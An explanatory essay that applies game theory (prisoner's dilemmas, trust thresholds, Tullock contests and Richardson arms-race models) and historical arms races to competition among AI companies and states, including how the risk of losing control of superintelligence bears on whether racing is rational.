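# The Cost of Mutual Vigilance Among AI Developers and States

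## What mutual vigilance is and why rivals keep paying for it

In mutual vigilance, rivals each keep up a costly effort because of the other, although both would be better off if they stopped together. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, are current examples. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies slow the rate at which they improve their most capable models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported him. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on September 22 the two companies released competing models within hours of each other and cut their prices. These were cheaper models for everyday work and not a major advance in capability, so neither company had plainly broken its word. But they were in a price war, which Ara Kharazian, an economist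 at the finance company Ramp, said was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) attributes their race to the deep split between the two companies.

Vigilance is costly effort that a company or a state keeps up because of a rival. Money that a laboratory would spend on chips or guards even without a competitor does not count. The effort takes three forms: monitoring the rival, racing it, and deploying defences against it.

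Monitoring means finding out what the rival can do and what it is likely to do next. AI companies track how far their models are ahead of or behind others. Amodei wrote in a November essay that American frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Such an estimate takes steady attention to other companies' work. States monitor both rival governments and companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers took DeepMind's abilities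 as a sign of what the United States could do.

The September releases are an example of racing between companies. A state races when it funds its AI developers or frees them from rules to keep another state from getting ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises governments that give up AI rules for the sake of speed, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Part of what a state loses by racing this way is safety, which does not appear in any budget.

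Defensive deployment is anything a side puts in place to counter what its rival might do. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company had by then found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A state deploys defences when it uses AI to guard its networks against another state's hackers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman published with the company's president, Greg Brockman, on November 30, 2026, lists defence against cyber threats among AI's current national security uses. Anthropic's delay also shows that one form of vigilance can replace another, since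 the company raced a little less and put more into defence.

### The basic game

A simple game shows why both sides stay vigilant. Two rivals, A and B, each hold a position worth 10 to them, such as a share of a market or a degree of military security. Staying vigilant reduces a side's payoff by c = 2. If only one side relaxes, it suffers an exploitation loss of L = 6, and the vigilant side gains G = 3. The numbers are invented, and the argument requires only that L and G both exceed c.

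| | B relaxes | B stays vigilant |
|---|---|---|
| A relaxes | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 11 |
| A stays vigilant | A 11, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

If B relaxes, A keeps its 10 by relaxing too, but gets 10 − 2 + 3 = 11 by staying vigilant. If B stays vigilant, A gets 10 − 6 = 4 by relaxing and 10 − 2 = 8 by staying vigilant. A does better by staying vigilant whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay vigilant and end at 8, although each would have kept 10 if both had relaxed.

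Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by staying vigilant whatever the other does. The outcome of 8 each is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. A side that relaxed alone would fall from 8 to 4. The better outcome of 10 each is unstable because either side could get 11 by becoming vigilant again. A research agenda on cooperation and advanced AI by the Effective Altruism Foundation describes arms races the same way: both sides would gain from disarming, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up.

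The equilibrium costs each side c, or 4 for the pair. Both sides drop from 10 to 8, so neither gains on the other, and anyone who looked only at the gap between them might conclude that the spending was keeping things steady. One side cannot save the money for both by relaxing first. If it relaxes while the other stays vigilant, the pair holds 4 + 11 = 15 in total, which is less than the 16 they hold when both are vigilant.

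A British army memo from 1903, quoted in a footnote to Jervis's (1978) *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, has almost exactly this structure. W. G. Nicholson was advising on whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". Nicholson recommended building, since building would lead at worst to a draw and not building could be much worse. As Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is the box in the table worth 10 to each. Nicholson also wrote, a sentence after conceding the expense,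 that Britain would be "no worse off" if both built, which counts its strategic position but not the money it spent.

In the table, when B relaxes, A gains 11 − 10 = 1 by staying vigilant, because it can take advantage of B. When B is vigilant, A gains 8 − 4 = 4 by staying vigilant, because it protects itself. The need for protection is enough to keep both sides vigilant. If G were 1 instead of 3, a side that stayed vigilant alone would get only 9, less than the 10 it gets when both relax, so neither would want to leave a relaxed world. But two sides that were already vigilant would still be stuck, because a side that relaxed alone would get 4 instead of 8. Whether they could get out would depend on how confident each was that the other would relax too. The level of confidence a side needs is its trust threshold. A mutual vigilance equilibrium is a situation in which every rival stays vigilant,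 none gains by relaxing alone, and all would be better off relaxing together. It can arise whether or not any rival wants to exploit another.

The table describes a single choice, but companies and states choose repeatedly and can react to each other. Jervis noted that constant vigilance is no longer the only rational answer once the players expect to repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this for two profit-seeking AI firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm racing at full speed. In one equilibrium, firms with equal capabilities both pause while they are not too far above the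 threshold and race once they are well above it. The prospect that both will race later gives each firm a reason to hold back now.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about states. In its model, rivals cut their effort on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, to the lowest level they can get away with. Its result differs from that of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mainly because the two papers assume different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes that a state cares about its capability relative to its rival's, since defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI is a distant one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms share an interest in avoiding a disaster. Racing is therefore not inevitable between self-interested rivals, but whether it happens depends largely on whether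 they fear the technology as much as they fear each other.

### The security dilemma

Two sides can end up in this position even when neither wants to attack. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) called this problem the security dilemma. He described groups, such as states, that live next to each other with no authority above them. Each has to worry that the others might attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to be safe. That power makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Since no group can ever feel entirely secure, the cycle continues.

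Jervis contrasts security between states with safety at home. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States have few such measures. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies. The British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald said of the naval talks between the world wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. That may well have been true, but Japan was concerned with what the British fleet could do.

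In the game, a plain aggressor is after G. It wants something the other side has, and will go on wanting it however safe it feels. Each side in a security dilemma is instead trying to avoid L, and would gladly stop competing if it could be sure of the other. Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Jervis with showing how states whose goals are fundamentally compatible can still end up in competition and even at war.

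From outside, a rival that builds AI out of fear is hard to tell apart from one that hopes to win, because both build the same things. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development partly on the ground that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This can sound like caution to an American reader, but a Chinese official could read it as a plan to get there first and stay there, and conclude that China should hurry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of an AI arms race generally works this way, justifying the conduct that makes each side insecure. The argument is based on theory rather than measurement, and it leaves open how much of the present competition comes from fear and how much from the hope of winning.

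### Three conditions

The idea of mutual vigilance applies only under three conditions, each of which can fail to hold. Relaxing alone must be dangerous, relaxing together must preserve the rivals' relative positions, and the vigilance must have little value of its own.

Relaxing alone is dangerous when L is larger than c. In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because its American competitors are only months away. States have the same worry on a scale of years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk from AI very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Yet he also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, before any deal with China, to buy time and show that the offer of a deal is serious. These positions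 are consistent because L grows with the time a side spends relaxed, so a leader can keep its lead through a short pause but lose it in a long one. Anthropic's delay is a case of a company relaxing a little on its own, and how much the company lost by it will become clearer when the next models come out.

People can also disagree about how large L is. Jervis recounts that when American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. In his account, states that can absorb a blow have a further advantage, because they can wait to see what the other side does and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign.

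Rivals can relax their vigilance together only if doing so preserves their relative positions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes an invented case that meets this condition. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with the main rival over autonomous weapons, and if both sides sign and enforce a strict limit, they keep rough military parity. Amodei makes a similar claim about real developers. He argues that coordinated pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than one could without stopping, would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Nobody has yet carried out such a plan. A follower may also not want to preserve its relative position, since an agreement that keeps the American lead intact would keep China second.

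Both sides may lose from a joint slowdown even when the gap between them stays the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rival's capability counts against it. A state that gives up a unit of capability alone loses a full unit of security. If both give up a unit, each loses one and gets ψ back. Neither state's security changes if ψ = 1, but each is half a unit worse off if ψ = 0.5, because capability was worth something to it apart from the rivalry. A slowdown would leave both sides worse off than the race did if this loss exceeded what they saved on vigilance.

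The last condition concerns the benefits of vigilance itself. If vigilance brings a side a benefit b whatever its rival does, the waste per side is c − b. With b = 1 the waste falls from 2 to 1, and with b = 2 the two sides save nothing by relaxing together. Some of Anthropic's 18,000 repairs will keep out ordinary criminals as well as rivals. Other benefits go to people outside the game, so neither rival counts them. OpenAI argues that competition between AI companies drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the price war of September 2026 supports the argument to some extent, because customers kept the money that OpenAI and Anthropic gave up by cutting prices.

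## How much trust each side needs before it can relax

In the basic game, no amount of trust would let the two sides relax, because a side gains more by exploiting a relaxed rival (G = 3) than it loses by staying vigilant (c = 2). If G is only 1, a side that exploits a relaxed rival gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by relaxing too. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to relax if it is confident enough that the other will.

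A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides relax and a worse one in which both stay vigilant. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis retells. Hunters can trap a stag and eat well, but only if everyone stays at his post. Each would rather have stag than rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a rabbit should chase one too, or he will go hungry.

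### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability, as A sees it, that B will relax. If A relaxes, its expected payoff is 10 − (1 − p)L, because it suffers the exploitation loss whenever B turns out to be vigilant. If A stays vigilant, its expected payoff is 10 − c + pG. Relaxing is the better choice when p is above

p* = (L − c) / (L − G).

This is A's trust threshold. With L = 6, c = 2 and G = 1, it is 80%. If each side thinks the other is only 75% likely to relax, both stay vigilant, although both would rather relax together.

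The threshold depends on how much A loses from each of two possible mistakes. If A relaxes and B does not, A gets 4 when it could have had 8, a loss of 4. If A stays vigilant and B relaxes, A gets 9 when it could have had 10, a loss of 1. A should therefore relax only if the odds that B will relax are better than four to one.

The threshold rises with the loss from being exploited, L. Each side would need to be 50% sure that the other will relax if L were 3, and 90% sure if L were 11. The threshold also rises with the gain from exploiting a relaxed rival, G. It is 89% when G is 1.5, and once G exceeds the cost of vigilance, c, even certainty isn't enough. A higher c lowers the threshold, to 40% when c is 4. If vigilance also brings each side a benefit of 0.5 whatever the rival does, its net cost falls to 1.5 and the threshold rises to 90%.

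Jervis thinks the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. By the same reasoning, insurance against exploitation can hold a group together. When Jervis was writing, one proposal would have guaranteed white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argued that this would make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to leave before the others did.

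### Which game AI rivals are in

Reassurance can end mutual vigilance in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters which one AI rivals face. The argument that they face a prisoner's dilemma rests on how much the loser of a race would lose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post that disputes this argument, quotes two people who make it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" around the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A country a few months behind might stay behind for good. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas making a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

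*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses a simple model in which two countries each choose a steady pace or a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to develop it gets a payoff F and the second gets S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a steady country facing a fast one has a smaller chance, x. If either chooses the fast pace, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, here called K, to account for dangers such as war, misuse of the AI and loss of control over it.

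A country that speeds up while its rival stays steady gains (0.5 − x)(F − S) from its better chance of being first, but loses K, the shared cost. If F = 10, S = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. When K is less than 2, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When K is more than 2, it is also stable for both to stay steady, and the game is a trust dilemma. The study therefore allows for both games, despite its title. Its model also implies a trust threshold. Speeding up brings the gain of 2 whatever the rival does, but it brings on the shared cost only if the rival would have stayed steady. If p is the chance that the rival will stay steady, a country should stay steady when p × K is more than 2, which means when p is above 2/K. This threshold is 0.8 when K is 2.5 and 0.1 when K is 20.

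The most doubtful assumption in this model is that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. Under this assumption, a country that expects its rival to speed up adds no danger by doing the same. If two hurried programmes were much riskier than one, a country might hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that real countries may differ in what they stand to gain and how they judge the risk.

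In another version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn returns on ordinary AI in the meantime. If steady development earns more than haste during that period, restraint can last even where K alone is too small to prevent a race. However, it lasts only while AGI seems far off. If both countries came to expect AGI within a year or two, the interim returns would matter little compared with the prize for being first.

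Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs that make people want to race, namely that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. On those same assumptions, they say, a rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack data centres and chip factories to prevent it. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over the rest of their country, which could end its democracy.

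In the illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. The threshold is so low because a race destroys nine-tenths of what each side has, compared with a fifth in the basic game.

In a contrasting example from the same paper, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China is 20% likely to build one if it does not. It counts Chinese superintelligence as no better than human extinction. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States would then build. With these numbers, it would need to be 90% sure of Chinese restraint before it stopped. The added dangers of war and of tyranny at home bring that threshold down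 towards 11%, but Katzke and Futerman give only arguments for these dangers, not estimates. Their case also does not apply to people who want to race for other reasons, such as the economic benefits of AI.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further by looking for conditions in which a state would pause development of superintelligence whatever its rival did. They set the value of winning safely at 1. They assume that a state that pauses has no chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead the leader is, and how uncertain the technology is.

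By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. This assumes the uncertainty parameter σ is 0.1, the lower of the two values the paper plots. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If σ is 0.2, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A large capability gap between the states can produce a result that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

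In this model, however, a state that pauses can still build a superintelligence. If both states pause, one of them builds a superintelligence that is perfectly safe. If one state pauses while an equal rival races, the state that paused still wins about 18% of the time when σ is 0.1. A real moratorium would offer neither a safe superintelligence nor a chance of winning, so the model probably overstates the value of pausing.

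Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as more damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. None of this shows how a head of government would weigh a catastrophe against winning the race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, where Roussel works, concedes that the major powers still seem to expect more gain than harm from racing. A reader replied that China is not really in this race, because it mostly wants cheap models in wide use. If that is right, a model with two racers does not fit the situation.

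*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the dispute to two numbers: q, the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and r, the ratio of how bad that would be to how good winning would be. If a rival is not building, it is better not to build either once q exceeds 1/(1 + r). That threshold is 50% if r = 1, 10% if r = 9, and 1% if r = 99. Ash thought that q would have to be "well north of 50%", which is true only if r is well below 1. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, so the game could be a trust dilemma by their own estimates.

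The post concludes that an agreement is feasible above the switching point, meaning that neither side would want to break it if it were sure the other would keep it. Just above that point, though, each side would have to be almost certain of the other. The trust threshold in this model is (1 − q)/(qr). With r = 9, it is 1 when q is 10%, 0.63 when q is 15% and 0.44 when q is 20%. The post is right that a greater fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does raise the trust threshold. The increase may be enough to keep both sides racing, so Ash's point about retaliation is still somewhat persuasive.

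The two sides may also disagree about q. Suppose r is 9 for both, but one government puts q at 20% and the other at 5%. The second government will race whatever happens, so the first, which would have preferred to stop, has to race as well. Leaders also don't always want what their countries want. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may have a strong personal reason to hurry. For such a person, r could be close to 1.

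All these arguments lead to a trust dilemma if a shared catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough. They differ more in their estimates of that likelihood and severity than in the structure of the game. The estimates that matter most are those of the leaders of the United States and China, who have not published any.

### How doubt spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a trust dilemma can end in an arms race even when nearly everyone in it is peaceful. In its model, two states decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, which may be political or moral as well as financial, but not the other's. A few kinds of state have costs so low that they arm in any case. The others arm only if they think their rival is likely enough to do so. The point at which they switch is the trust threshold given above, with each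 state's own cost in place of c.

Suppose that 10% of possible rivals always arm, and that the trust thresholds of the other 90% are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. A state that knows this can be at most 90% sure that its rival will relax. That isn't enough for states with thresholds above 0.9, who make up 18% of the total, so they arm too, raising the share that arms to 28%. States can now be at most 72% sure of a rival, so everyone with a threshold above 0.72 arms, and the share rises to about 60%. The chance of meeting a relaxed rival is then about 40%, which is below every remaining threshold, so all the rest arm. Each side can reason through all these steps before anyone has built a weapon.

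If the thresholds of the 90% who are not hardliners are instead spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, a 90% chance of meeting a relaxed rival is enough for all of them to relax, and the share arming stays at 10%. Fear would begin to spread only if more than half of possible rivals were hardliners. With the higher thresholds, even 1% would have made everyone arm, though in more steps. Lowering the thresholds of ordinary states can therefore do more to prevent a race than reducing the number of hardliners.

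Baliga and Sjöström prove a general result: an arms race is certain, however rare the hardliners are, under what they call the multiplier condition. The condition holds when each group that arms frightens enough others into arming, as happens if the costs of arming are spread evenly. It fails if states that arm readily are rare enough. The spiral also needs doubt on both sides, because doubt about one state could not spread in this way if everybody knew what the other wanted.

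Baliga and Sjöström show that talking first can help, even though every state wants its rival to disarm and will say whatever brings that about. In their solution, each state calls itself a dove or a hawk before choosing whether to arm. Peaceful states say "dove", and so do hardliners, who are lying. The fairly tough states in between, which care most about matching what their rival does, say "hawk". If both states say "hawk", both hold back, because each has learned that the other is not a hardliner. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", they hold back unless one of them is lying.

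This works because it separates the doves from the fairly tough states, through which fear had spread from the hardliners to everyone else. A peaceful state that hears "dove" now faces either another peaceful state or a hardliner, and it can risk not arming if hardliners are rare enough. The probability of an arms race then falls from one to almost zero. However, a hardliner will sometimes arm alone against a state that trusted it, and no form of talk in this model can remove that danger without bringing the race back. The model also has other solutions in which talk prevents a race only about half the time, or in which states ignore it. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless because both sides arm whatever they hear.

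Baliga and Sjöström compare their types with real negotiators. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 to head off a battleship race between Britain and Germany. The Germans took a hard line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Germany signed a treaty limiting its fleet to 35% of Britain's, which Hitler did not intend to respect. Germany sounded much friendlier in 1935 than in 1912 but was more dangerous. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Conciliatory words are therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both speak in favour of slowing down, they are saying what a company would say whether or not it was sincere.

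In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that one side's toughness provokes the other when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it tends to make the other side more cautious.

### Offence and defence

Jervis also uses the advantage of attacking as one of two conditions for judging how severe a security dilemma is. To assess this, he asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether it does better to strike first or to wait. The other condition is whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and combining the two gives four possible worlds.

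| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell them apart | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides may be safe enough |
| States can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

When attack has the advantage, L and G are larger, so rivals need more trust or cannot relax at all. Whether they can tell attack from defence affects p. A state that builds only forts shows its neighbours that it is not about to invade, and they would have some warning if it began to buy tanks. Jervis's nuclear example is the missile submarine. Its missiles in the 1970s could destroy cities in retaliation, but they probably could not hit many military targets and were of little use against other submarines. A country that wanted only to deter an attack could build missile submarines and do without anti-submarine weapons.

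Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the facts. Before 1914 European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage. Jervis places pre-war Europe close to the doubly dangerous world, but he thinks it would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

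It is hard to say whether AI favours attack or defence. If the first country with superintelligence could disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, attack would have an overwhelming advantage. Katzke and Futerman note that this would take a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. In computer security, attackers and defenders use the same skills. Anthropic fixed the security problems it found in its own systems, but an intruder with the same list would have known where the company was weak. Which side benefits depends partly on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owner can fix it.

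Telling attack from defence is harder still. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". This applies even more to a general-purpose AI model, which can both write a company's software and plan an air raid. Katzke and Futerman concede that the military and civilian uses of such systems are nearly impossible to tell apart.

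They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, though this could change if developers learned to train models with less computing power or across many scattered sites. Even now, the size of a data centre shows how much computing power a country has but not how the country intends to use it. Present-day AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table. A sudden superintelligence would put its developers in the doubly dangerous world, unless rivals could recognise the projects building it.

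### Two opposite mistakes

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence projected that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting of missiles he did not have, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The United States was actually ahead. By September 1961, American analysts had used photographs from new spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and even that was too high. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

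The opposite mistake followed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had given up its own biological weapons, so they thought they were protecting themselves even while they exploited the other side's trust.

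In the game with G = 1, a player loses four times as much from misplaced trust as from misplaced suspicion. In these two cases, misplaced suspicion probably did more harm. The missile gap helped to start a build-up that both countries paid for over many years, while the Soviet Union never used its secret weapons against the United States. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The exploitation loss was small enough that the United States did not need to trust the Soviet Union very much.

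## How large the waste can grow

In the basic game, each side spends a fixed 2 on vigilance out of a position worth 10. Real rivals choose how much to spend, and how much is worth spending depends on what the other side spends. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of this choice, now called the Tullock contest. Rivals compete for a prize worth V. None of them gets back what it spends, and the more a rival spends compared with the others, the better its chance of winning.

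### Spending to win a prize

When two rivals spend x and y, the first wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent r, the contest's decisiveness, measures how much outspending a rival improves a side's odds of winning. When r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of money buys one ticket, so a side that spends 60 against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time. When r = 2, the same side wins 69% of the time.

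Suppose the prize is worth 100 and r = 1. If B spends 10, A's best reply is to spend about 22. B's best reply to 22 is about 25, and A's best reply to 25 is also 25, so neither has reason to change its spending further. Each has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had spent 1. Each can expect to win 50 on average and has spent 25, so together they have spent half the value of the prize competing for it.

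With n equal rivals, each spends

rV(n − 1)/n².

Four rivals spend 18.75 each, less than either of the two did, but together they spend 75. As the number of rivals grows, the total approaches the full 100. The same arithmetic applies when the rivals divide the prize, as companies divide a market. *The theory of contests*, a 2007 survey by Luis Corchón, includes such a case, in which the formula gives each side's share of what they all produce.

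A higher r makes each unit of spending more effective, so rivals spend more. When r = 2, two rivals spend 50 each and use up the whole prize. The formula stops holding when r is above n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.33 for four. At r = 3, it gives spending of 75 each for an even chance at 100, and either rival would do better to spend nothing. But if one spent nothing, the other could win with almost nothing, and the first would then gain by coming back in. No fixed amount is stable, so each side has to vary its spending unpredictably. According to the economist Christian Ewerhart, Michael Baye and colleagues proved in 1994 that when r is above 2, two rivals have an equilibrium in which their spending uses up the whole prize on average.

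Rivals who judge their chances correctly never spend more in total than the prize on average, because any of them could stay out and lose nothing. But *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites a long series of laboratory experiments in which players spent more than the equilibrium amount, and sometimes more than the prize. One possible reason is overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) proves that total spending can exceed the prize if there are enough rivals and they overrate their chances enough. Because the result depends on the number of rivals, it fits a crowded market better than a contest between two states.

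The waste therefore depends heavily on V and r, which nobody can measure for AI. If a lead of a few months could decide the contest permanently, as Aschenbrenner believes, both are very high. Rivals who shared that belief could spend nearly as much as winning was worth to them. If customers switch easily between AI companies and a lead never lasts long, V is smaller and so is the waste.

Because only the ratio of spending matters, two equal rivals could both cut from 25 to 2.5 and keep even odds. Each would then expect 47.5 instead of 25. But if A then raised its spending to about 13, it would win 84% of the time and expect about 71, while B would expect only about 13. This is another prisoner's dilemma, made harder because the gain from cheating is largest when spending is lowest. At 25 each, one extra unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point, which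 is worth roughly the unit spent, compared with about 8 points at 2.5 each.

### When one side is ahead

Suppose A's spending counts three times as much as B's, perhaps because A has better researchers. With r = 1, A wins with probability 3x/(3x + y). A 1% increase in either side's spending moves the odds by the same amount, so both sides spend the same sum, 18.75, and A wins 75% of the time.

A can expect 75 − 18.75 = 56.25 from this contest, and B can expect 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. If B proposed splitting the prize evenly instead of competing, A would refuse, because 50 is less than 56.25. But if they split it 75/25 without spending anything, each would gain 18.75. The total waste is 37.5, compared with 50 between equals, so a leader and a follower also have less to save by relaxing together.

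An agreement must therefore preserve at least most of the lead. Both sides gain from any split that gives A between 56.25 and 93.75. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a bargain of this sort. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the others, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, promised not to acquire any.

The two sides also have to agree on who is ahead. If each thinks its own spending counts three times as much as the other's, each will insist on at least 56.25. These demands total 112.5, so no division of 100 will satisfy both sides. Overconfidence can therefore prevent an agreement as well as raise the spending that the agreement was meant to avoid.

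Expectations about the future matter in the same way. A leader that expects its advantage to grow from 3:1 to 9:1 would expect 81 from a later contest, so it might turn down a permanent 75 today. A follower that expects to catch up would also have reason to refuse.

### Reacting to a rival's arms

In the Tullock contest, rivals go straight to the equilibrium. An older model, by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, follows two states as they react to each other over time. As Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, describes it, each state builds at a rate that depends on the threat it sees and on its own population's resistance to the expense. If the two states are alike, the equation for each is

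x′ = ky − ax + h.

Here x is a state's own level of arms, y is its rival's, and x′ is the rate at which x changes. The term ky is the reaction to the rival's arms, and ax is the resistance, which grows as arms become more of a burden. The constant h represents reasons to arm that do not depend on the rival's arms, such as an old grievance.

With k = 1, a = 2 and h = 3, arms stop changing when each state has 3. If neither reacted to the other (k = 0), each would settle at 1.5, so half of what each state holds is a reaction to the other. If both start at 1.5 and begin to react, each will want (1.5 + 3)/2 = 2.25. Once both reach 2.25, each will want 2.63, then 2.81, and so on towards 3. If only one state stopped reacting, it would settle at 1.5 and its rival at 2.25, so one side's restraint also lowers the other's arms, though not all the way to 1.5.

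The level rises quickly as reactions get stronger, from 6 when k is 1.5 to 15 when k is 1.8. Once k reaches 2, reaction is as strong as resistance and arms grow without limit.

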